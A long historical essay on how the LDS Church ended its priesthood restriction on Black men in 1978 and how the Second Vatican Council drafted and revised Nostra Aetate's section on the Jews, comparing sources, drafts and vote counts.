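Defenders of the bar argued from scripture. God cursed Cain and put a mark on him, which they took to be black skin. They reasoned that Cain's line survived the Flood through the wife of Noah's son Ham. The Book of Abraham, a scripture that Joseph Smith produced, places her descendant Pharaoh in a lineage without the right to the priesthood. They concluded that Black men, as people of the same descent, also lacked that right.

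Edward Kimball shows that little of this is in the texts. God's punishment applied only to Cain, and the mark protected him from being killed. No scripture identifies the mark as blackness or makes Cain an ancestor of Ham's wife. Pharaoh may have lacked the right to the priesthood simply because he claimed it through a woman, in a society that traced priesthood from father to son.

The argument also had a moral problem. Latter-day Saints believe that God punishes people for their own sins and not for Adam's, so it was hard to see why a faithful man should suffer for Cain's. Church writers answered with another belief, that every person lived with God as a spirit before birth. They reasoned that if God is just, a spirit he sent into a cursed lineage must have done something to deserve it. B. H. Roberts, a church leader and historian, suggested in 1885 that these spirits had not been "valiant"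 in a war in heaven. Joseph Fielding Smith, an apostle, spread the idea in a widely read 1931 book.

Nobody had any evidence of the fault; believers inferred it from the penalty, which they already assumed was just. As far as Edward Kimball can tell, Young never used this explanation, and according to one report he said that the spirits born into Cain's line were pure. The explanation was also hard to reconcile with Joseph Smith's teaching that children who die too young to be accountable go to the highest heaven, since this teaching included Black children.

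In 1963 Eugene England, a Latter-day Saint scholar, asked Joseph Fielding Smith privately whether a faithful member had to believe the explanation. Smith said yes. When England asked for the scripture behind it, Smith reread the passages, thought for a while and changed his answer to no. He said he had always assumed it because he had been taught it, and that he had received no revelation on the matter.

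### The official reasons in 1949 and 1969

The church's leaders had to state their reasons for the priesthood bar more formally once members began to question it. In 1947, when the First Presidency was considering missionary work in Cuba, its representative asked Lowry Nelson, a Latter-day Saint sociologist, about the island's racial mix. Nelson replied that the whole policy dismayed him. The First Presidency answered that the bar had been church doctrine since Joseph Smith's day and that no leader had ever questioned it. From 1949 it sent a standard statement to anyone who asked. It issued a second statement in a letter to local leaders on December 15, 1969, and made it public the following month.

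| | 1949 statement | 1969 statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin** | A direct commandment from God, in force since the church's founding | The teaching of Joseph Smith and his successors |
| **Reason** | The curse on Cain's descendants, and the conduct of spirits before birth | Reasons from before mortal life, known to God but "not made fully known to man" |
| **When it would end** | After all of God's other children had received the priesthood | At some time, perhaps through continuing revelation |

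In 1949 the church described the bar as "not a matter of the declaration of a policy but of direct commandment". Edward Kimball thinks this went beyond the evidence, and says nobody has ever suggested the bar rested on an unpublished revelation. E. Dale LeBaron, a BYU professor of church history who was leading the South African mission in 1978, reads the sentence as reaffirming the church's position and points out that not all revelations become public.

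By 1969 the First Presidency had stopped citing Cain to explain why Black men could not hold the priesthood, and it no longer taught that they would receive it only after everyone else. It still attributed the bar to Joseph Smith and placed its cause before birth. According to Edward Kimball, most leaders privately continued to believe the older explanation. But the church's official position was that it did not know the reason for the bar, which it enforced for another eight years.

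### Could leaders end it on their own authority?

David O. McKay, president from 1951 to 1970, changed how the rule worked several times without claiming a revelation. In 1954 he ended the requirement that male converts in South Africa trace every family line back out of Africa before receiving the priesthood. In 1958 he decided that Fijians were not related to Africans and could be ordained. From 1965 missionaries in Brazil assumed that a man was eligible unless they had evidence otherwise. McKay would rather ordain a man by mistake than wrongly exclude one, but he made no exceptions once a man's African ancestry was established.

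McKay told several people that the bar was a policy and not a doctrine, but he regarded the policy as inspired and believed that only God could end it. Marion D. Hanks, a senior church leader, recalled McKay saying that he had "pleaded and pleaded" for an answer and had not received one.

His counselor Hugh B. Brown started from the same premise but argued that, since no revelation had established the bar, leaders could lift it by an ordinary administrative decision. Harold B. Lee, a senior apostle who became president in 1972, believed the bar was doctrine and would end someday, but only when God said so.

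Brown may have come close to ending the bar. His grandson Edwin Firmage, who edited his memoirs, asserts that in 1969 Brown persuaded the apostles to end it while Lee was away, and that Lee had them withdraw the agreement when he returned. Lee's son-in-law and biographer, L. Brent Goates, told Edward Kimball that he doubted there had been any such agreement. Each man was describing a relative he admired, and the minutes that could settle the matter are unavailable. The nearest thing to contemporary evidence is a journal entry by Ernest Wilkinson, BYU's president, from October 27, 1969. N. Eldon Tanner, McKay's other counselor, had told him that Lee was inflexible and that in any meeting the others would go along with Lee, whatever they felt. The entry makes Lee's veto believable but doesn't prove that the apostles had first agreed.

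Lee then persuaded Brown and Tanner to send out the statement of December 1969. Brown signed reluctantly, after insisting that it include support for civil rights. Ten days later the *Salt Lake Tribune* quoted him as saying the policy would change "in the not too distant future". He later called this a personal opinion. McKay, who had been incapacitated for several years, died in January 1970.

### Converts the church could not organize

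While leaders argued over procedure, people in West Africa were joining the church, although it had no missionaries there. In 1961 LaMar Williams, who answered the church's mail from Africa, flew to Nigeria to meet some of his correspondents. Ten pastors who had not known about one another were waiting at the airport. Williams went home with the names of 15,000 unbaptized believers.

A congregation needs priesthood holders to baptize and bless the sacrament, so the First Presidency planned to send white couples to perform the rites for Sunday schools that Nigerians would lead. In March 1963 a newspaper, the *Nigerian Outlook*, condemned the church as racist, and the government refused the missionaries visas. The First Presidency dropped the effort in 1965, and civil war soon followed. In Accra, Ghana, a congregation that had formed around a single copy of the Book of Mormon lent it out for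 a few minutes at a time. When Lynn Hilton, an American church member, visited in 1969, its members asked him to baptize them. He gave them blessings instead and promised to send more books, according to the church's 2017 student manual.

In Brazil the rule was hard to apply at all. American missionaries judged race by genealogy, while Brazilians judged it by appearance, and in some areas perhaps 80 percent of people had some African ancestry. As Brazilian members took over from the missionaries, they paid less attention to family trees. In 1975 Kimball, who had become president at the end of 1973, announced a temple for São Paulo. Black members gave money and labor to help build a temple they did not expect to enter. Rudá Martins, who had joined the church with her husband Helvécio in 1972, sold her jewelry to help pay for it.

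Kimball told his son that he had not yet decided to end the bar when the temple was announced, and that he had expected the church to investigate members' ancestry even more carefully. But the temple, due to open in late 1978, made that expectation harder to sustain. Officials would have to sort worshippers by ancestry, and mistakes were nearly certain because many families had no records to prove theirs.

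Among the pressures on the leaders, growth abroad has the strongest evidence, because they cited it themselves. They opened the 1978 letter by giving thanks that people of many nations had joined the church, and said this had inspired them to seek every blessing for every worthy member. Kimball wanted missionaries everywhere, and he used to study a large atlas with an adviser, David Kennedy, who would put his hand over Africa and say that they could not go there. LeBaron reports that after the revelation, Kimball told Kennedy to take his hand off the map.

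### Protest at home

The civil rights movement made the bar notorious in the United States. In 1963 the Utah branch of the NAACP threatened to picket the church's general conference, but dropped the plan after Brown promised to read a statement supporting civil rights. Between 1968 and 1970 there were at least a dozen demonstrations or violent acts when BYU teams played other schools. Opponents refused to play or wore black armbands, one spectator threw acid, and Stanford broke off athletic relations. Many people turned missionaries away because of the bar.

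Protest could change church practice quickly when no doctrine seemed to be at stake. In 1974 the NAACP sued the Boy Scouts of America because church-sponsored troops chose their senior leaders from boys who held a priesthood office. The church soon dropped the requirement. It responded to the campus protests by setting up a public relations department. Kimball disliked coercion over the priesthood bar, particularly from people who did not want to hold the priesthood, and he thought outside pressure made a revelation less likely.

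LeBaron argues that outside pressure cannot explain the 1978 revelation, because by then it was minor compared with the 1960s. He is right about the timing, which counts against the idea that protesters forced the decision that June. But the timing does not rule out an effect, because protest had already turned a rule that few white members ever had to think about into a public embarrassment that every president after McKay had to answer for. On May 19, 1978, Chase Peterson, a Harvard administrator and church member, wrote to Kimball that the lull in outside pressure was an opportunity to act. Kimball later told a grandson that the letter had been very helpful. If Peterson's reasoning influenced him, protest helped to raise the question, and its decline made an answer easier to give.

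The church had a precedent for yielding openly to force. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, told members in the Manifesto to stop entering plural marriages, citing the government's threat to seize church property, including the temples.

### Black members and historians

Few Black members protested publicly. They had joined knowing the rule, and many thought it improper to challenge a prophet. In June 1971 three Black men in Salt Lake City, Ruffin Bridgeforth, Darius Gray and Eugene Orr, asked the church for help keeping its few Black members active and bringing back those who had drifted away. Three apostles, Gordon B. Hinckley, Thomas S. Monson and Boyd K. Packer, met with them several times. In October the church organized the Genesis Group, with Bridgeforth as president. Members attended their usual congregations on Sundays and met together at other times. The group gave them chances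 to lead and speak that they did not have elsewhere.

The group divided in 1976, after the church excommunicated Douglas Wallace, a white elder who had baptized a Black man and ordained him in defiance of the rule. Some members then signed a petition asking Kimball to commit to a date when Black men could be ordained. Others could not bear the quarrel, and people on both sides left. There is little sign that the petition moved Kimball. The group probably mattered because it put three apostles, who would all take part in the 1978 decision, in regular contact with faithful Black members who were excluded from the priesthood. Kimball himself went to the group's picnic and took Christmas baskets to its leaders.

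Meanwhile, researchers were re-examining the bar's history. In 1967 the sociologist Armand Mauss concluded that the explanations based on Cain and premortal life were speculation and that the bar rested on tradition. Stephen Taggart, a University of Utah student, proposed that it began in Missouri in the 1830s. According to a summary in Dialogue, an independent Latter-day Saint journal, he argued that the church's early leaders brought abolitionist ideas from New York and retreated from them when they met hostile, pro-slavery settlers. The First Presidency discussed a draft of Taggart's work in September 1969, and it convinced Brown. A worldly origin for the bar fit Brown's view that leaders could simply end it.

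Lester Bush, a Latter-day Saint physician, thought Taggart had the origin wrong. In 1973 he published a study of more than fifty pages in *Dialogue*, based on an exhaustive search of the documents, and concluded that the earliest clear evidence of the bar dated from Brigham Young. This was in one respect more awkward than Taggart's theory, because the church's statements of 1949 and 1969 both relied on Joseph Smith. Bush ended by asking whether any modern prophet had received unequivocal confirmation that the policy came from God, whatever its history. Archives could not answer that question, which Mormonr reproduces in *LEB writes seminal article offering critical origin analysis of priesthood/temple restriction*.

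The church did not punish him at the time. In February 1974 he told Leonard Arrington, the church's official historian, that he had received many letters of congratulation and no official criticism. He had also heard that someone from headquarters, perhaps Packer, had asked his local leaders about him and dropped the matter after they spoke well of him. *45 years ago today* (Today in Mormon History, 2019) reproduces the diary entry in which Arrington recorded this.

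Historians have given Bush much of the credit for the 1978 revelation. *Revisiting* (Fleming, 2010) calls his article a significant factor in the change, and *Lester Bush's Pioneering Contribution on Mormonism and Race* (Bringhurst, 2024) calls its role crucial. The direct evidence of its influence is thinner. Packer received a draft, and a church employee saw the apostle Bruce R. McConkie reading the published version. On May 25, 1978, the apostle Mark E. Petersen drew President Kimball's attention to an article tracing the bar to Young, which Edward Kimball thinks was almost surely Bush's. By then President Kimball had privately made up his mind. The article more plausibly helped by removing an obstacle, since a president who believed that Joseph Smith had set the rule would have found it much harder to question.

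### From March to September 1978

When Kimball became president, he told reporters that the policy was the Lord's and that he knew of no change coming. Privately, he asked his counselors in 1975 to consider what early leaders had said about it, and in June 1977 he invited at least three senior leaders to write memos on the question. McConkie, who had strongly defended the bar in print, reported that nothing in scripture prevented a change. That autumn Kimball asked a visiting economist, Jack Carlson, what would happen if the church changed the policy, and said he worried about dissent among members in the American South and even among the apostles. None of this was visible from outside. LeBaron recalls that about six months before the revelation, the First Presidency sent him a letter restating the bar.

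On March 9, 1978, the apostles agreed unanimously that any change must rest on a revelation that the president received and announced. This settled the old dispute over procedure in Lee's favor, though he and Brown had both died by then. Kimball asked the apostles to fast and pray. He had been going to the Salt Lake Temple alone, sometimes more than once a day, and he carried a key so he could enter at night.

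On March 23, Kimball told his counselors that he had spent much of the night in reflection and felt he should lift the priesthood restriction. They said they would support him. All three saw no need to hurry and decided to talk to the apostles again before making a final decision.

Kimball could probably have announced his conclusion then. McConkie later said that if Kimball had received the revelation alone and asked members to sustain it, they would have done so. But the church expects its leaders to be unanimous on such a change, and Kimball had seen the question divide them under McKay. No new argument could change the fact that the apostles had spent their lives quoting earlier presidents who said the time had not come, and Kimball did not want them merely to defer to him. Packer said a few weeks afterward that a single objection would have made Kimball put the matter off.

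On April 20 Kimball asked the apostles to join him in praying for an answer, and then spoke with them individually. At a meeting on May 4 the apostle LeGrand Richards reported seeing a bearded man in white above the organ who looked like Wilford Woodruff, the president who had issued the Manifesto. On May 30 Kimball read his counselors a handwritten draft removing the racial restrictions. They asked G. Homer Durham, who supervised the historical department, to do more research, and canceled the lunch that usually followed Thursday's meeting with the apostles so that everyone could continue fasting.

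That Thursday, June 1, the senior leaders held their regular monthly meeting in the temple for about three and a half hours. At the end, Kimball asked the apostles to stay. Ten of the twelve were there, since Petersen was in South America and Delbert Stapley was in the hospital. Kimball told them that his reluctance had faded and he had reached a tentative decision, but that he would defend the old rule to the death if God wanted it kept. They talked for about two hours. Eight apostles spoke in favor of change without prompting, and the other two did so when he called on them.

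Then Kimball asked if he could lead the prayer. The men present agree that during it they all felt a powerful certainty that the bar should end, but they describe the experience differently. McConkie writes in *The New Revelation on Priesthood* (Deseret Book, 1981) that the voice of God spoke to Kimball and that "we all heard the same voice". L. Tom Perry felt something like a rushing wind. Hinckley said there had been no such sound, and that the Spirit had whispered into their minds. Kimball told his son that it had not been an open vision and that he did not want to make it "different from what it was". McConkie, too, warned teachers against stories that Joseph Smith or Jesus had appeared.

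Critics pointed to the months of consultation and called the revelation a corporate decision. Edward Kimball, who documents the consultation more thoroughly than anyone, regards it as the normal pattern of revelation, in which a person studies a question, reaches a tentative answer and asks God to confirm it. The First Presidency's letter has the same structure: God "by revelation has confirmed that the long-promised day has come". An outsider can accept this sequence and still think that the final step was a shared emotion among thirteen tired, fasting men who had just agreed with one another. The records don't settle which reading is right, but they show that at least one participant had expected a different outcome. Marion G. Romney, Spencer W. Kimball's second counselor, told the other leaders that he had supported the search for an answer without believing that Kimball would get one,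 and that left to himself he would have kept the policy.

The leaders next had to agree on an announcement. Hinckley, Packer and McConkie each drafted a proposal, the First Presidency revised a combined version on June 7, and the apostles edited it the next day. Some wanted to wait for the general conference in October, or at least for a meeting of mission presidents the following week. McConkie argued for releasing it at once because he said it would leak and Satan would use the delay to "make it appear that we're being forced into it". Rumors were already going around the office building. He also understood that the timing could affect how people judged the revelation. An announcement made during a new boycott or lawsuit would look like surrender, and believers who would otherwise have accepted the change as God's word might reject it if they thought the prophet had given in to pressure.

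Kimball telephoned Petersen in Ecuador, and the First Presidency went to Stapley's hospital bed. Both men agreed, which made the Twelve unanimous. At seven in the morning on June 9, Kimball presented the decision to the church's other senior leaders in the temple and told them he would not announce it without hearing from them. They approved it unanimously, and Tanner left the room to give the letter to the press office. The leaders were instructed not to interpret it. Nobody had written down any words of the revelation, so the letter is the only official text, and the church later added it to its scriptures as Official Declaration 2. Two days later Joseph Freeman, who had once held his feverish son while another man gave the blessing, became the first Black man in Utah to receive the priesthood after the announcement.

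The members voted on September 30. Ensign's *Revelation on Priesthood Accepted, Church Officers Sustained* (1978) records that Tanner read the letter to the general conference and asked members to accept the revelation as "the word and will of the Lord". He saw no opposing hands and moved on to a new retirement status for older leaders. Edward Kimball found only one other reference to the change in the rest of the conference, an indirect sentence from McConkie.

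## Nostra Aetate: how a council changed Catholic teaching on Jews

Outside researchers can read six main versions of *Nostra Aetate*'s section on the Jews, dating from 1961 to 1965, along with many of the bishops' speeches and most of the vote counts. They cannot read the minutes of the 1978 meetings in Salt Lake City. The Council of Centers on Jewish-Christian Relations (CCJR) publishes the drafts in English. The finished declaration is the shortest of the Second Vatican Council's sixteen documents. It has 41 sentences, 17 of them about the Jews, and its supporters needed five years to get it passed.

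### What the church had taught

Catholics had inherited three connected ideas about Jews. The first was that Jews were guilty of deicide, the killing of God, for Jesus's death. The second was that God had punished them for it by scattering them to wander without a homeland, like Cain. The third, called replacement theology or supersessionism, was that the church had taken Israel's place as God's people, so the old covenant had lapsed and Jews mattered only as possible converts. Thomas Stransky, an American priest who worked on the council's text, describes this tradition in the magazine *America*. He adds that nobody could say how many bishops, priests and lay people still held it in 1960.

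No council had made the deicide charge binding doctrine, whereas the Council of Vienne had made it heresy to defend usury. The charge rested on a few New Testament verses, above all the crowd's cry in Matthew's gospel, "His blood be on us, and on our children", and on the early Christian writers known as the Church Fathers. *The Church and the Jews*, Hershcopf's history of the debate for the American Jewish Year Book, quotes several of them, including Eusebius, who thought the Jews had been blinded by their deicide, and John Chrysostom, who called the synagogue a house of demons. But the official catechism of 1566, which followed the Council of Trent, taught priests that Christians who sin bear more guilt for Jesus's death than the Jews did, because Christians know whom they are offending.

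Church law held that Jews must live in subjection. Augustine had taught that God preserved the Jews in their dispersion as witnesses to the scriptures, so Christians must not destroy them. Medieval popes therefore forbade Christians to kill Jews, baptize them by force or desecrate their cemeteries. But in 1205 Pope Innocent III wrote that the Jews' guilt for crucifying Jesus had condemned them to perpetual servitude, and in 1234 his letter became part of the church's main collection of law. The Fourth Lateran Council of 1215 ordered Jews to dress so that Christians could tell them apart.

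Replacement theology had the firmest backing. In 1442 the Council of Florence declared that the rites of the Jewish law had ended with Christ, and that Jews could not be saved unless they joined the church before they died. As late as 1943 Pope Pius XII wrote that the New Testament had taken the place of the Old Law, which Jesus's death had abolished. Neither the council nor the pope stated in these texts that God had cursed or rejected the Jewish people, which left later bishops some room to revise the teaching.

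### Isaac's audience and the pope's mandate

The demand for change began outside official channels. Jules Isaac, a French Jewish historian known to generations of pupils for his school textbooks, began tracing the Christian roots of antisemitism during the German occupation and continued after the Nazis murdered his wife and daughter. He called what he found the "teaching of contempt" and argued that it was bad history as well as bad theology. For instance, most Jews already lived outside Palestine before Jesus was born, so their dispersion could not be a punishment for his death.

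In the summer of 1947 Catholics, Protestants and Jews met at Seelisberg in Switzerland and issued ten points for Christian teachers, which drew heavily on Isaac's suggestions. They asked teachers to stress the bonds between Judaism and Christianity, to tell the story of Jesus's death without arousing hostility toward Jews, and to stop teaching that Jews were under a curse. Isaac's own list of eighteen points followed in 1948. He had an audience with Pius XII, but it achieved little.

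Isaac tried again with John XXIII on June 13, 1960. He had only half an hour, so he summarized the long memorandum he had brought. He told the pope that an anti-Jewish tendency and a biblical one were competing in Catholic teaching, that the anti-Jewish one had the firmer hold, and that a voice "from the summit" could show the way. Others also petitioned that spring. CCJR lists a statement against antisemitism by the faculty of the Pontifical Biblical Institute in April, and a set of recommendations that John Oesterreicher and his colleagues at Seton Hall University in New Jersey signed five days before the audience. The pope was already familiar with the subject. As a Vatican diplomat in Istanbul during the war, he had helped Jews to escape, and in 1959 he had removed the word "perfidious" from the Good Friday prayer for the Jews.

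John XXIII sent Isaac to see Augustin Bea, a German cardinal and Bible scholar whom he had just chosen to head a new office for relations with other Christians, the Secretariat for Promoting Christian Unity. On September 18 the pope and Bea went over Isaac's proposals. On Bea's recommendation, the pope asked the secretariat to reflect on "the Jewish question" while it prepared for the council. Its members were surprised when they heard about this in November. In a popular version of the story, the pope responded to Isaac by ordering a council document on the Jews, but Stransky, who was on the secretariat's staff, calls this a myth in his America article.

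Bea himself may have encouraged the legend. In November 1963 he told the bishops that he had prepared a statement on the Jews at the late pope's "express command". John XXIII had confirmed the mandate in a handwritten note after the council's first session. But in 1960 John had asked for reflection, and Bea's staff, with the pope's consent, turned that into a text for the bishops to vote on.

The secretariat was the only preparatory body for the council that did not belong to an existing Vatican department (Melloni, 2015, *The "Nostra Aetate" Generation*). If the subject had not gone to the secretariat, it would probably have gone to the Holy Office, the guardian of doctrine, which Melloni thinks would have been disastrous.

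### Converts and Jewish advisers

Several of the men who worked on the text came from Jewish families. Oesterreicher was born to Jewish parents in Moravia, became a Catholic priest in Vienna, and opposed Nazi antisemitism in print before he fled. Gregory Baum grew up in Berlin, reached England as a teenager, and converted after the authorities interned him in Canada as an enemy alien. Bruno Hussar, a Dominican priest who advised the council, was born in Cairo to Jewish parents.

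The historian John Connelly focuses on converts like these in *From Enemy to Brother* (2012). He argues that converts, most of them from Judaism, developed the ideas that led Catholics to abandon anti-Jewish theology, and that the church would not have done so without them. The old teaching had helped endanger their relatives, and as Catholics they could argue with bishops from shared premises.

Crane and Moore (2013), in *Cracks in the Theology of Contempt*, accept that the German-speaking converts were important but add a French line of influence. It includes the philosopher Jacques Maritain, a convert from Protestantism, and his wife Raïssa, who came from a Russian Jewish family. Maritain rejected both the deicide charge and the image of Jews as accursed before the council did, and Oesterreicher regarded him as a teacher. Crane and Moore also include Henri de Lubac, a French Jesuit who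 denounced antisemitism in clandestine writings during the German occupation. Neither he nor Bea was a convert. Connelly's case is therefore stronger for the claim that the ideas came mostly from converts than for the claim that only converts could have had them.

The converts had not been raised in the church, and their enemies used this against them. As the first session ended in December 1962, every bishop found in his box an anonymous, privately printed book of some 900 pages called *The Plot Against the Church*. It claimed that a Jewish fifth column was at work among the clergy, which Hershcopf takes as a reference to the converts around Bea.

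Bea also asked Jews for advice. Before the secretariat's first full meeting, he met Nahum Goldmann, the president of the World Jewish Congress, and requested a joint memorandum from Jewish organizations. In 1961 the American Jewish Committee sent him a 32-page study of slurs and omissions in Catholic textbooks. Hershcopf prepared that study, so her history, like Stransky's, is partly a participant's account. In May 1962 Rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel asked the council to reject the deicide charge and to recognize Jews as Jews, not as potential converts.

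Many Jews thought such requests undignified or dangerous. Joseph Soloveitchik, a leading Orthodox rabbi, called the proposed text "evangelical propaganda" and discouraged theological dialogue with Catholics. In October 1964 fourteen American and international Jewish organizations jointly declared that it would be improper for Jews to offer the council suggestions about religious doctrine, although several of them had been doing something close to that for three years.

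### Six drafts

The drafters went back and forth on deicide and conversion, sometimes within a few months.

| Version | Blame for Jesus's death | Hope for the Jews' future | Jews' standing with God |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 1961** | No mention of deicide, but unjust to call Jews accursed | Union with the church | Beloved for their ancestors' sake |
| **November 1963** | Wrong to call Jews accursed or deicidal; no blame for the whole people, then or now | None stated | "Very dear to God" |
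| **March 1964** | Teachers must never present Jews as rejected, cursed or guilty of deicide | None stated | Old Covenant, mentioned only as past |
| **September 1964** | Jews not a rejected nation; no blame for Jews "of our time" | Entry into the people of God | Paul's list of Israel's privileges |
| **November 1964** | Ban on "guilty of deicide" restored; no blame for the whole people, then or now | A day when all peoples serve God together | God's gifts and call irrevocable |
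| **1965** | Jewish authorities "pressed for" the death; no blame for all Jews then, or for Jews today | As in November 1964 | As in November 1964 |

The 1961 draft never reached the bishops. Cardinal Alfredo Ottaviani, who headed the council's Theological Commission, refused to receive the secretariat's papers because he held that theology belonged to his commission alone. Then in June 1962 the World Jewish Congress announced that Chaim Wardi, an Israeli government official, would attend the council as an observer. Arab governments protested, and the Vatican's secretary of state withdrew the text from the agenda with Bea's agreement. Hershcopf thinks it is impossible to know whether conservatives would have blocked the text anyway.

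To get the text restored, Bea assured the pope that it would imply no recognition of the State of Israel. His staff then attached it as a fourth chapter to the popular draft on Christian unity, which protected it for a time. A fifth chapter, on religious liberty, followed. But on November 21, 1963, the council's moderators called a vote on only the first three chapters and promised one on the others "in a few days". The session closed on December 4 without that vote.

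Bishops objected for different reasons. The patriarchs of the Eastern Catholic churches in the Middle East feared reprisals, because they led small minorities in overwhelmingly Muslim countries at war with Israel. An Egyptian bishop said privately that he and his colleagues could not go home unless they showed their opposition. A group of mostly Latin American, Italian and Spanish bishops argued that the text contradicted the church's consistent teaching and challenged its drafters to prove it from tradition, starting with scripture. Bishops from Asia and Africa asked why a council that praised the Jews would ignore the religions of most of the world's people.

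This last complaint was the easiest to address, and addressing it helped with the others. Once the drafters had added passages on Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism, the document no longer dealt only with Jews, and Arab Catholics could defend it more easily at home. Melloni regards the expansion as a deliberate dilution, but Stransky, looking back forty years later, believes it saved the section on the Jews.

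The most disputed version appeared in September 1964. The council's Coordinating Commission had reworked the text, and when Cardinal Bea presented it, he made clear that his secretariat was not responsible for the changes, as CCJR's *Submitted Draft* records. John Heenan, the archbishop of Westminster and Bea's vice president, blamed "inexperienced experts", and bishops soon learned that the changes had come from the Secretariat of State. The new version dropped the ban on the word "deicide". It cleared only the Jews "of our time" of blame, which left the Jews of Jesus's day under suspicion. It also added that the church expected "in unshakable faith and with ardent desire" that the Jewish people would enter it.

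American newspapers had published the text before the session opened, and Jewish reaction was fierce. Heschel called the text "spiritual fratricide" and said that if he had to choose between conversion and death, he would rather go to Auschwitz. Some of the reporting made matters worse. According to a note in American Jewish Archives' *Vatican Council II, 1964* (1964), the *New York Times* had added a phrase about "eventual union with Christians" to a sentence the drafters had deliberately left vague.

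Yet the passage on conversion had a precedent in the secretariat's own 1961 draft, so it was not simply a conservative insertion. That draft, as CCJR prints it, has the church awaiting union with the Jews "with unshaken faith and deep longing". Bea's drafters had dropped this hope by 1963, and whoever revised the text in 1964 put back a very similar one. Bea's office had apparently changed its mind about what Catholics could decently say to Jews while it was hearing regularly from Jews.

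### The debate of September 1964

Cardinal Ignatius Tappouni, the Syrian Catholic patriarch, spoke for himself and four other Eastern patriarchs. He called the declaration "inopportune" and asked the council to drop it, though he did not dispute its theology. Two days after the debate began, Syria's prime minister urged the heads of his country's Catholic communities to press the pope to stop the declaration.

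CCJR's *The Council's Deliberations* reports that Ernesto Ruffini, the firmly conservative archbishop of Palermo, agreed that nobody could blame Jesus's death on the Jewish people in general. He also called the word "deicide" a kind of silliness, since no one can kill God. But he wanted Jews to acknowledge that Jesus's condemnation was unjust, accused them of backing the Freemasons, and asked that the text urge Jews to love Christians in return. By then few speakers were defending the deicide charge itself. They were arguing over whether the church should disown it by name, and whether Jews owed something in exchange.

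Cardinal Achille Liénart of Lille answered the demand for scriptural proof. In the Acts of the Apostles, Peter accuses his Jewish listeners of killing "the Author of life", then tells them that they and their rulers acted in ignorance. Paul writes to the Corinthians that the rulers of this world would not have crucified the Lord of glory if they had understood. Liénart concluded that those who condemned Jesus were guilty of refusing to believe in him, not of knowingly killing God. He added that Peter, after accusing the crowd, still told them that God's promise was for them and their children, which he could hardly have said to a people God had rejected.

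Other bishops pointed to the harm the word had done. Stephen Leven of San Antonio said that the council was not dealing with a philosophical term but with a word of infamy that Christians had invented and used to justify slaughter. Heenan warned that everyone now knew an earlier draft had rejected the charge, so if the council removed the rejection after a full debate, people would conclude that the church still believed it.

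Most speakers wanted the stronger text back. On October 9, however, the council's secretary general told Bea that new mixed commissions would review the sections on the Jews and on religious liberty. Leading cardinals protested to Pope Paul VI, who took their side, and the secretariat kept control. Its November draft restored the ban on "deicide" and replaced the hope for the Jews' conversion with a hope for all peoples. The council's official explanation, which CCJR reproduces, was that many bishops had asked to avoid "any appearance of proselytism". On November 19 the council's leaders angered most of the bishops by postponing the vote on religious liberty, but the next day they let the vote on the text about the Jews go ahead.

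### What the final bargain cost

Supporters had won a vote in principle, but opponents had almost a year to press for amendments. Arab governments lobbied the Vatican and its ambassadors. Conservatives said that a flat denial of deicide could seem to contradict the Gospels, where Jewish leaders hand Jesus over for execution. Christians also believe that Jesus was God, so denying that anyone had killed God might sound like denying that Jesus was divine.

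In the spring of 1965 the secretariat removed "deicide" again, this time at Paul VI's suggestion, according to Time's *The Vatican Council*. It added that the Jewish authorities and their followers had pressed for Jesus's death, and that many Jews had opposed the spread of the gospel. The church would now "deplore" hatred of Jews rather than deplore and condemn it. In return, supporters got a text that named antisemitism for the first time and covered hatred "at any time and by anyone", which could include the church's own members.

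Time reports that Bea opposed the changes, but he defended them on the council floor in October. According to JTA's *Ecumenical Council Votes on Statement on Jews; Deicide Omitted*, he told the bishops that the new wording expressed exactly what the old had meant by rejecting the charge of deicide, and that the church reserved the word "condemn" for formal heresy. His first argument is logically sound, because people who are not guilty of a death cannot be guilty of deicide. The second is hard to believe, since his own office had used "condemn" in its drafts since 1961 without apparent difficulty. Heenan's warning from the year before also still applied, because dropping "deicide" a second time, after so much publicity, was bound to look like a retreat even if the substance survived.

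| Date | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| **November 20, 1964** | Section on the Jews | 1,770 | 185 |
| **November 20, 1964** | Whole declaration | 1,651, plus 242 with reservations | 99 |
| **October 14, 1965** | Shared heritage and dialogue with Jews | 1,937 | 153 |
| **October 15, 1965** | Whole declaration | 1,763 | 250 |
| **October 28, 1965** | Final vote | 2,221 | 88 |

The bishops voted on eight questions in October 1965. The passages on the Jews drew the most opposition, though never more than 285 votes against. Stransky connects that figure with the word "deicide", but it is hard to interpret. A bishop could have voted no because he thought the text excused the Jews too readily, or because he wanted the stronger wording back.

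On October 28 only 88 bishops, about 4 percent, still voted against the declaration. Stransky thinks most of those who switched preferred a flawed declaration to none. Bishops also feel some pressure to show unity in a final public vote, when the pope is about to promulgate the result. The 250 votes against it two weeks earlier are therefore probably a better measure of real opposition.

### Reading the section on the Jews

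The final text's argument depends on chapters 9 to 11 of Paul's letter to the Romans. Paul, himself a Jew, was trying to explain in the 50s AD why most Jews had not accepted Jesus, and what this meant for God's promises to them. In chapter 9 he lists, in the present tense, what belongs to his people, including the covenants, the law and the promises. In chapter 11 he says that God has not rejected them. He compares Israel to a cultivated olive tree and gentile Christians to wild shoots that God has grafted onto it, and he warns the gentiles not to boast, because the root supports them. He expects that in the end "all Israel will be saved", and says that God's gifts and call are irrevocable.

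The council used nearly all of this. It borrowed the list of privileges and the olive tree, and it affirmed that God still holds the Jews dear for the sake of their ancestors. It broadened Paul's expectation about Israel into a hope that all peoples will call on God with one voice on a day "known to God alone." Because the bishops left the time and manner to God, they could hope that Jews and Christians would one day unite without asking Catholics to bring it about. They did not say that Jews need no conversion, nor did they forbid Catholics to seek it. The Anti-Defamation League's *Nostra Aetate* claims that the text dismisses any church interest in baptizing Jews, which goes further than the wording.

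The bishops also used Paul's letter selectively. The verse in which he calls the Jews beloved first calls them enemies as regards the gospel, and the declaration omits that half. It also does not cite the cry of the crowd in Matthew, or Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, which speaks of the Jews "who killed the Lord Jesus". But the drafters did include a hostile passage from Luke's gospel, the complaint that Jerusalem failed to recognize the time of its visitation, presumably to reassure bishops who feared that the council was rewriting the New Testament.

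The bishops rejected the charge of guilt against "all the Jews, without distinction, then alive" and against the Jews of today, wording that leaves individuals responsible for what they did. They were more guarded about the curse. In the translation in CCJR's *On the Jewish Religion*, Christians should not present the Jews as rejected or accursed by God, "as if this came from the Holy Scriptures". The last phrase could be read as forbidding Catholics only from claiming that scripture supports the curse, which might then have some other basis. That reading is strained, because the text has just affirmed that God still loves the Jews. The earlier instruction never to present them as cursed had left no such loophole.

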